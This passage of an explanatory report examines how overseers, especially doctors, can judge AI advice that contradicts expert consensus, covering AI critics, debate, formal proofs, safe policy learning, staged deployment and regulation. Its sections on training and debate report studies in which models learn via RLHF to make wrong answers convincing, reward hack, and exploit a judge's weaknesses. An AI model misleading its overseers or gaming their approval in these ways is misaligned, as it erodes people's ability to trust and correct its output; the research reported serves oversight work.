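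When raters saw quotations, their majority votes on the difficult sentences raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. By a later round, the raters were more practised, and their unaided accuracy over all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's ratings and confidence along with everything else made the raters less accurate than they were with no help. A hospital that adopts a display because it helped new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have experience.

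This gives an overseer a good reason to ask for the lab result or the trial before reading the AI's interpretation. The study is weaker evidence about advice that contradicts experts, because its correct ratings came from careful human raters and its quotations came from published web pages. If the raters and the pages had shared a mistake, people who followed the quotations to the wrong answer would have counted as correct.

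### Asking another model to find the flaw

When an overseer doesn't know which claim to doubt, a second AI can search for the weak point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

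The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
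| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A good critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

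In the two pairings that failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it had little to add. Those judges also did less checking once they had heard from a critic, and summarised its objections as evidence in themselves. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to show that these conditions always matter. But the results suggest measuring, before relying on a critic, whether it finds errors that the overseer misses and whether the overseer actually checks what it says.

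Earlier research had similar limits. According to Elasky and colleagues, critiques by AI models help people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invent flaws. Larger models write better critiques, but their answers are also harder to criticise.

If the experts are wrong about drug B, a critic that learned from the same medical literature will probably object to the AI's recommendation, and doctors will find the objection familiar and convincing. An objection that only repeats the guideline adds nothing, because the overseer already knew that the experts disagreed with the AI. The overseer should ask the critic for evidence that could settle the point, such as a test result that contradicts the AI's account of the patient or a trial in which the drug failed. If the critic can find no such evidence, the overseer has a small reason to take the recommendation more seriously.

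### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person or weaker model decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

In theory, a debate can let a judge assess a very long argument by checking a single step. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. If the opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, ten rounds lead to the false step. But an opponent may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Medical arguments also often weigh many true considerations against each other, so there may be no false step to find.

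Debate experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not read, and debate made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and on these debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Part of the benefit in the first study probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which fits Jain and colleagues' findings about quotations.

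A newer experiment tested whether debate can overcome a judge's mistaken beliefs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had pointed out that research on scalable oversight rarely examined such biases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person answered a related question, read an exchange and answered again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each.

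Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy, in which a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily explain the 9-point gap between their final scores.

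Two further results are more useful to an overseer. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers were given with that much confidence. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before they read it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

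AI judges corrected their false beliefs less reliably. The researchers instructed several models to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. When given the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. All three are older models, but a hospital that plans to have an AI judge the debates should test how well the model it uses corrects false beliefs.

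Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct position 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, they abandoned a correct position 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A panel that reviews an AI's advice should therefore not consist of copies of one model.

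None of this shows that debate would correct a mistake shared by experts. The false beliefs in the experiment were laypeople's, so the debater arguing for the truth could draw on established science. When the experts are wrong, established science supports the debater arguing for the false claim, and the opponent may have only a few contrary results to cite. A judge who gives published consensus its usual weight will then choose the wrong side. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a mistaken consensus is one such error.

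### When the AI learns from the overseer's verdicts

Developers also use people's verdicts to train AI systems, and this can make those verdicts less informative. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kinds of answers they rate highly. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this training can make wrong answers more convincing without making the model right more often.

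Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and doctors approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 75% of all answers, and 84% of the approved answers are right. Training on their approval then teaches the model to write more persuasively, so that doctors approve 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. They now approve 87.5% of all answers, and the model appears to have improved. But it is still right 70% of the time, and only 76% of the approved answers are right.

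Researchers have since tried using debates in training, so that a model also learns to expose persuasive mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task well. RLAIF is training on an AI judge's ratings instead of a person's. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of such a benefit. They also describe a study in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters more accurate at mathematical reasoning but taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The training helps, but the judge's approval is still weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be for a model that had never trained on that approval.

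Another approach trains a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In a prover-verifier game, researchers first train a small checker on solutions labelled right or wrong. A larger model then practises writing correct solutions that the checker accepts and, in a second role, wrong solutions that it also accepts. The checker learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the checker should become harder to fool and the correct solutions easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues note that the goal is legible reasoning, not true conclusions. If the experts who label the solutions share a mistake, the checker learns to reject correct solutions that contradict it, and the larger model learns to write clear arguments for it.

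In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns directly from a weaker supervisor's labels, and researchers test whether it becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* treats this as a model of how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves. The strong model can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's errors are scattered. Suppose experts mislabel 20% of cases at random. For each kind of case, 80% of the labels are right, so a model that learns the most common label for each kind will be right every time.

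Now suppose that experts are always wrong about one kind of case, which makes up 20% of the total, and right about the rest. Their labels are again 80% accurate, but a student that learns the usual label for each kind will copy every mistake. Weak-to-strong training removes the noise in individual experts' decisions, but not the errors they share. A strong model might not copy these mistakes because it has learned the right answer from other data. The overseer would see only that the model disagreed with the labels, and further training on them would tend to remove the disagreement.

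### Proofs that no one has to take on trust

Mathematics has recently provided some of the clearest cases of an AI being right when experts were wrong. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the exponent ω, where the best methods need roughly n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω is 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this result contradicts a long-standing conjecture.

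On the same day, OpenAI released a proof about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since 1965, the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples. The new result shows that, in the standard theoretical model, the minimum is about N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how anyone can check the proof. OpenAI wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step against a fixed set of logical rules.

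Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the whole proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. The check found no unfinished steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. When Ikesan replaced the square root in the claimed result with a cube root, the altered claim failed the check. The outcome did not depend on whether Ikesan trusted OpenAI or on what experts had believed about the Fourier transform.

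People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong one. Here the statement is short and readable, and Maier found that it matches the paper. People also have to trust the checking program. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a short, bogus proof of that theorem pass. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and checking a proof with a second, separately written program protects against others like it. Both tasks take much less work than understanding a 41-page paper.

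Without a formal proof, even specialists have to rely on judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that multiplies n-digit binary numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which experts had widely believed impossible. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the claimed speed "utterly ridiculous" by previous standards. Harvey studied the algorithm with an AI's help and concluded that the result was plausible, but had not checked most of the details. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

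### Why a treatment cannot be proved right

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics, the premises are axioms and definitions that everyone has agreed on. The drug discussed earlier cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, but its side effects kill 1 in 100. A program like Lean could verify that, given these figures, the drug saves lives on balance among patients whose risk is above 5%. It couldn't verify that the drug cuts the risk by a fifth or that this patient's risk is above 5%, because finding that out requires observing patients.

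Better premises would not remove the difficulty entirely. A valid derivation cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The trial with survival rates of 60% and 50% was compatible with the drug killing anywhere from none to 40% of patients, so no derivation from its results can show that the drug will not kill a particular patient. An AI that claimed to have such a proof would have to assume something the trial did not show.

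Formal checking can still catch some errors in medical advice. A hospital could prove that its dosing software never exceeds a maximum dose. It could also require the AI to state its probabilities and the weight it gives to each outcome, and have a program confirm that the recommendation follows from them. A failed check would reveal an error in how the AI reached its recommendation. If the check passes, any remaining disagreement must be about the probabilities or the weights, which doctors can examine directly.

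### Judgements with slow results

Some disagreements are about judgements that neither a proof nor a quick outcome can settle, such as which research to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

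At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After discussion, when a researcher was highly confident in a preference, other researchers shared it 68% of the time. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

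The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and most other models were near chance. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so strong results on those tests do not guarantee agreement with these researchers.

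The labels are the experts' own preferences, so the test would mark Fable 5 wrong even when it was right to disagree with them. Baig and colleagues say that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify. A score of 60% therefore shows that Fable 5 often disagrees with experienced researchers, but it doesn't show who is right when they disagree.

Some of the models' errors can be detected without the labels. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, although the order can't affect which proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better when the two proposals came from different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of those 74 pairs.

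The researchers' discussions show which of their disagreements further evidence could resolve. About 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone did not know about earlier work, and both are easy to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually settle these. Experiments would not settle the 21% in which the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently.

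Other tests of research judgement use different answer keys. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' scores for 1,099 machine learning proposals, so it has the same limitation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers published the following year. Experts reviewed a selection without knowing who had written them, and gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* treats these ratings as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. That is the more likely explanation for most of them, but experts who had overlooked an opportunity might also rate it poorly.

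To find out whether the AI or the experts are right about safety proposals, someone would have to carry out the ones that experts reject. If funders support only the proposals that experts prefer, nobody learns how the AI's choices would have turned out, which is the selective labels problem again. The proposals in *TASTE* grew out of four-month projects with computing budgets of up to $15,000 a month. Showing that an AI is right in 60% of its disagreements with experts takes about 150 disagreements, and running both projects in each would cost up to $18 million in computing alone. Even then, it might take years to learn which projects had made AI safer.

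## Deciding what to do before the evidence is complete

An overseer rarely has years to wait for the evidence. The 68-year-old with chest symptoms, for example, needs a decision tonight. It can be right to follow advice that is probably wrong, or to reject advice that is probably right, depending on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's advice is right. If it is right, following it instead of the experts brings a gain of *G*. If it is wrong, following it brings a loss of *L*. Following the advice does better on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

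*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, and an AI that is right in 61% of its disagreements passes it. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and 61% is not enough. Under the same rule, it can also make sense to follow advice that is probably wrong, as with the earlier threshold of 1 in 21 for admitting the 68-year-old.

The probability should come from the AI's record in similar disagreements, not from its stated confidence. An overseer who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can allow for this by raising *L*. An overseer who has to decide now needs only the best estimate of *p*, but one who could collect more evidence first should also consider how uncertain that estimate is.

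### Reversibility, further tests and delay

A mistake does less harm if doctors can undo it. If they would notice within a day that a new drug was not working and switch back, the loss might fall from three times the gain to the same size as the gain. The threshold would then fall from 75% to 50%, so 61% would be enough. Surgery can't be reversed like this, but the experts' choice can be irreversible too. If the hospital sends someone home with an undetected heart attack, the patient may die before anyone can reconsider, so the experts' option is not always the cautious one.

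Often the overseer can order another test. Suppose the loss is again three times the gain, the AI has a 61% chance of being right, and the test identifies the right side 90% of the time. The test will support the AI about 59% of the time, and when it does, the AI will be right in 93% of cases. Following the AI only when the test supports it gains an average of 0.549*G* − 0.039 × 3*G*, or about 0.43*G*. Without the test, the overseer would follow the experts and gain nothing. The test is therefore worth ordering if its expense and any harm it causes, including harm from waiting, total less than 0.43*G*.

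A test that is right only 60% of the time would not change the decision here. Even a favourable result would raise the AI's chance of being right only to 70%, and the overseer would still follow the experts. A second doctor's opinion may be no more useful. In the ten datasets on human review, a second person's agreement raised the AI's chance of being right only to 68%.

Waiting can also reduce the gain. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. They point out that treatment for such clots has to start promptly, so seeking a second opinion could harm the patient. In the earlier example, if waiting for the test halves the gain, the test's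 value falls from 0.43*G* to about 0.16*G*.

### Changing practice only when the data guarantee an improvement

If no expert has ever followed the AI's advice, there may be no good estimate of *p*. One response is to keep to existing practice unless the data guarantee that a change would be an improvement. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this when the existing rule leaves no overlap. For example, if a hospital treats everyone with a risk score of 10 or more and nobody with a lower score, its records contain no treated patients with scores below 10.

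Where a new rule agrees with the old one, the method uses the recorded outcomes. Where they differ, it works out every outcome compatible with the data and with some assumption, such as a limit on how much outcomes can change from one score to the next. It then chooses the rule whose worst possible value is highest:

π_safe = argmax_π min_m V(π, m),

where *m* stands for any pattern of outcomes that the data and the assumption allow. The old rule's value is known, so its worst possible value is its actual value. The chosen rule therefore cannot do worse than the old one if the assumption is true. With a limited number of records, the researchers also allow for chance, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

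Suppose 70% of treated patients with a score of 10 recover, and the recovery rate under treatment changes by at most 1 percentage point per step in the score. At least 68% of patients with a score of 8 would recover if treated. If only 66% of them recover untreated, treatment is guaranteed to raise their recovery rate. For patients with a score of 5, treatment is guaranteed a recovery rate of only 65%. If 66% of them recover untreated, under the safe rule they go untreated, although treatment might raise their recovery rate to as much as 75%.

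In Ben-Michael and colleagues' numerical example, treatment helps everyone a little, and treating everyone would improve the average result by 4.2%. The safe rule lowers the minimum score for treatment from 10 to 4, which improves it by 2.5%.

They also applied the method to the risk formula from the Dane County bail trial. The formula gives arrestees points for factors such as a current violent charge and earlier convictions. It flags anyone with at least four points as at elevated risk of committing a new violent crime, and a flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail. If a violent crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the safe rule flags only people with six points, which removes 95% of flags. If it is worse than that, the safe rule is the existing one.

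Many people would consider a violent crime more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the method supports no change. Even the change it permits relies on a confidence level of 80% instead of the usual 95%. In a further analysis, the researchers changed the points for each factor and counted the burden of the judge's bail decisions instead of the burden of flags. They found no safe improvement at any meaningful level of confidence. The formula had little effect on the judge or the arrestees, so the researchers could not rule out from the data that a different formula would do harm.

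*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents a newer method in which a rule can abstain for people when the evidence is unclear, and existing practice applies to them instead. The method adopts the combined rule only if the lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its rate of false approvals stayed at or below 5%.

These guarantees permit few departures from current practice. Drug B, which only four of 200 similar patients received, would not qualify, and the hospital would keep giving the usual drug even if B were much better. This caution makes sense if a harmful change is far worse than a missed improvement. An overseer who considers them equally bad should use the best available estimate of *p* and the ordinary threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers only the average, so a "safe" rule can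 still make some groups worse off.

### Ruling out dangerous doses in advance

Doctors can also list the most dangerous errors before anyone uses the system. Festor, Jia and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four unsafe decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them across 984,269 recorded decision points.

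| Unsafe decision | Decision points where it could arise | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

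Doctors made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The researchers then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. The new version would have made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original system. It would still have chosen an unsafe dose at 1.9% of decision points.

A penalty makes the algorithm less likely to recommend a dose but doesn't rule it out, because a better predicted outcome can outweigh the penalty. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that penalties alone should not replace strict clinical limits. A hospital could instead program the software never to recommend these doses.

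However, a strict limit also blocks correct advice that breaks it. Doctors left more than half of the low-pressure cases untreated, and these patients tended to be less ill, so the definition of unsafe decisions may include some reasonable ones. Festor and colleagues also note that some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need high blood pressure. Strict limits are best reserved for doses whose danger is well established in the patients concerned.

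The system's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with about 0 for doctors. The penalties themselves lower the score, so this drop does not mean more patients would die. The estimates also come from past records, which had already proved unreliable for sepsis rules like this one.

### Introducing a system in stages

A hospital can begin where mistakes cost least and collect evidence as it goes. Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical system as a ladder with six rungs:

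1. Define the decision and the outcome in a way that makes clinical sense.
2. Check whether past records can support the comparison.
3. Estimate the system's value using several methods.
4. Test whether the result survives plausible changes, such as different patients or hidden confounding.
5. Study the system in actual care.
6. Keep checking it after adoption.

The first four rungs don't require any patient to receive the AI's treatment. For the fifth, Zhao recommends moving from silent use to limited decision support and then to controlled studies. An independent second opinion fits naturally after silent use, though it is not a separate rung.

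| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the AI advises on current patients, but nobody treating them sees the advice | How often it disagrees, whether its data are correct, and whether its diagnoses prove right | What would have happened under treatments nobody gave |
| Independent second opinion: another doctor judges the disagreements without seeing the AI's advice | Which disagreements also divide the doctors | Whether all the doctors share a mistake |
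| Limited use: doctors may follow the advice in a few closely watched, reversible cases | Practical problems, reasons for overruling, and frequent serious harm | Whether patients do better than under the experts' choice |
| Randomised use: chance decides between the two options in disagreements | The average effect of following the AI in those cases | Rare harms, or the effect on a particular patient |
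| Monitoring: the hospital tracks results after adoption | Changes in patients, advice, overrides and outcomes | Whether the AI caused a change in outcomes, if there is no comparison group |

Silent running can be quick when the answer soon becomes known. A hospital that sees 100 relevant patients a day, with disagreement in 5% of cases, collects 150 disagreements in a month, about enough to detect an AI that is right in 60% of them. The later stages take longer, and a small sample can make the AI look safer than it is. If none of the first 100 patients in limited use suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 3%.

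Monitoring becomes harder if the system succeeds. Once doctors follow the AI in nearly every disagreement, the overlap problem returns because few patients receive the experts' choice, and the records no longer show how similar patients would have done under it. The hospital could keep randomly assigning a small share of suitable patients to one option or the other, as long as genuine doubt remains about which is better.

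Zhao says a material change in the system's performance should trigger a review, a return to earlier practice or a new study. The hospital should choose the trigger before launch, because people who depend on a system may be slow to see a reason to stop using it. A substantially new version of the model should go back to silent running.

More immediate and less reversible actions should also require stronger evidence. An AI that suggests an extra blood test might need only silent running and monitoring, while one that changes doses by itself should be tested in a randomised trial. This ladder of evidence comes from a narrative review, so it offers no data on whether hospitals that follow it make fewer mistakes. It helps hospitals avoid mistaking a good result at one level for evidence at a higher one.

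### Deferring, weighing and overruling

Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they find that another source is more reliable than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a view called AI preemptionism, on which people should replace their own reasons with the answer of an AI they recognise as more reliable. The main argument for it is that deferring to the more reliable source gives a better track record. If an AI is right in 61% of its disagreements with a doctor on yes-or-no questions, the doctor will be right in 61% of those cases by always following it, but in only 50% by following it in a random half.

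Lange objects that the AI may not have considered something the user knows, and that a strong record can make it look infallible. A doctor who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained answer may also end up understanding the case less well. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's answer is a weighty reason that the user combines with others. Users should normally defer, but they should withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

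- The question is outside the area in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The third condition is little help when an AI contradicts an expert consensus, because if the experts are about as reliable as the AI, every such disagreement meets it and the user still has to decide whom to believe. The fourth condition covers Meehl's broken leg, so the overseer should check such claims against their past record, as Meehl advised.

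Weighing all the evidence is better than ignoring some of it only if each piece gets roughly the right weight. Many reviewers in experiments weighed it badly enough that they would have done better by always following the AI. A hospital can check whether this is true of its own doctors by reviewing past cases where they disagreed with the AI and comparing the results of their final decisions with those of always following it. It should rely on the doctors' judgement where they do better, and where they do worse, ask them for a specific reason, such as a fact missing from the record, before they depart from the AI's advice.

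A third position is that people should have the right to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues find versions of it in guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association. They object that such guidance does not specify when overruling is justified. To show the harm overruling can do, they cite Alton Towers, a British theme park where five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster after someone overruled a computerised safety system. A right to overrule determines who makes the decision, but that person still needs to estimate the odds and the stakes.

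Pozzi and colleagues also argue that the doctor does not have to choose between their own view and the AI's. In their example, the AI's advice might lead the doctor to consider a shorter course of blood thinners. This compromise may be the best choice, but the doctor would need to estimate its benefits and bleeding risk too, because a middle option is not necessarily safer.

### Whether a clinician in the loop provides safety

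Hospitals often rely on a "clinician in the loop" to review the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon argues in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026) that this cannot serve as a failsafe. In the article's opening example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but overruling it means extra paperwork and possible liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Toro-Tobon says this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

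Liability can also push the doctor's decision away from what is best for the patient. A doctor who fears a lawsuit mainly for overruling the AI has a personal reason to accept its advice even when it isn't likely enough to be right. The doctor's approval is then weaker evidence that the advice is good.

HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a similar argument from *The Lancet* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined duties for now. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some systems as tools that work without constant supervision, including in places with few clinicians. The relevant comparison there is with the care patients would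 otherwise receive, which may be much worse than a specialist's.

There is still a good case for keeping a clinician involved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding roles for a human overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone. A clinician can take over during a breakdown, or notice that the AI has read the wrong patient's file, without knowing more than the AI. In the intensive care simulation, doctors also stopped most of the extreme doses. But doctors are much less dependable at catching an error that looks like good advice.

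Clinicians also do things that tests of reasoning leave out, such as learning whether a patient fears bleeding more than another clot, which can change which treatment is right. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems can outperform people at complex medical reasoning, even when those people have access to the same systems, but adds that studies showing this do not reflect the whole of clinical practice.

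Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four requirements for a clinician's review to be useful: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Even with all four, a doctor who sees three disagreements a month cannot tell whether the AI is usually right about them. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a second layer of oversight, in which other people look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained.

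### What the law requires

In the United States, the law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its interpretation in guidance issued on 29 January 2026, which is not legally binding. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

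1. It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

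To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify a possible heart attack, so an AI that advised admitting the 68-year-old on that basis would probably not be exempt.

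Another example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has enough time to consider its advice. It still fails because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble their patients, or which factors most influenced the result.

The FDA expects exempt software to use information from well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed research and clinical guidelines. It generally expects the software to offer a range of options, but does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. It is hard to claim that only one option is appropriate when most experts would choose a different one.

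Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, according to the part quoted by Pozzi and colleagues. These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Under the original Act, the second group included many medical devices.

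Advice that goes beyond the doctor's knowledge can meet the American test, depending on where it comes from. If an AI has found three relevant trials the doctor had never read, the doctor can read them and judge whether their patients resemble this one. If the advice rests on a pattern in a million records that no published study describes, the doctor can check the inputs and the AI's past performance but not the pattern itself. Following the advice because of that performance means relying primarily on the AI, which the exemption rules out. The software can still reach patients as a regulated device, and the FDA then does some of the checking that the doctor cannot.

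The European right to override is easier to satisfy, because a person can reject advice without understanding it. But Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. They argue that an overseer must be able to intervene and must understand when to do so, and they warn that oversight without real power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. A doctor with full authority to override the AI could still make the results no safer if they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
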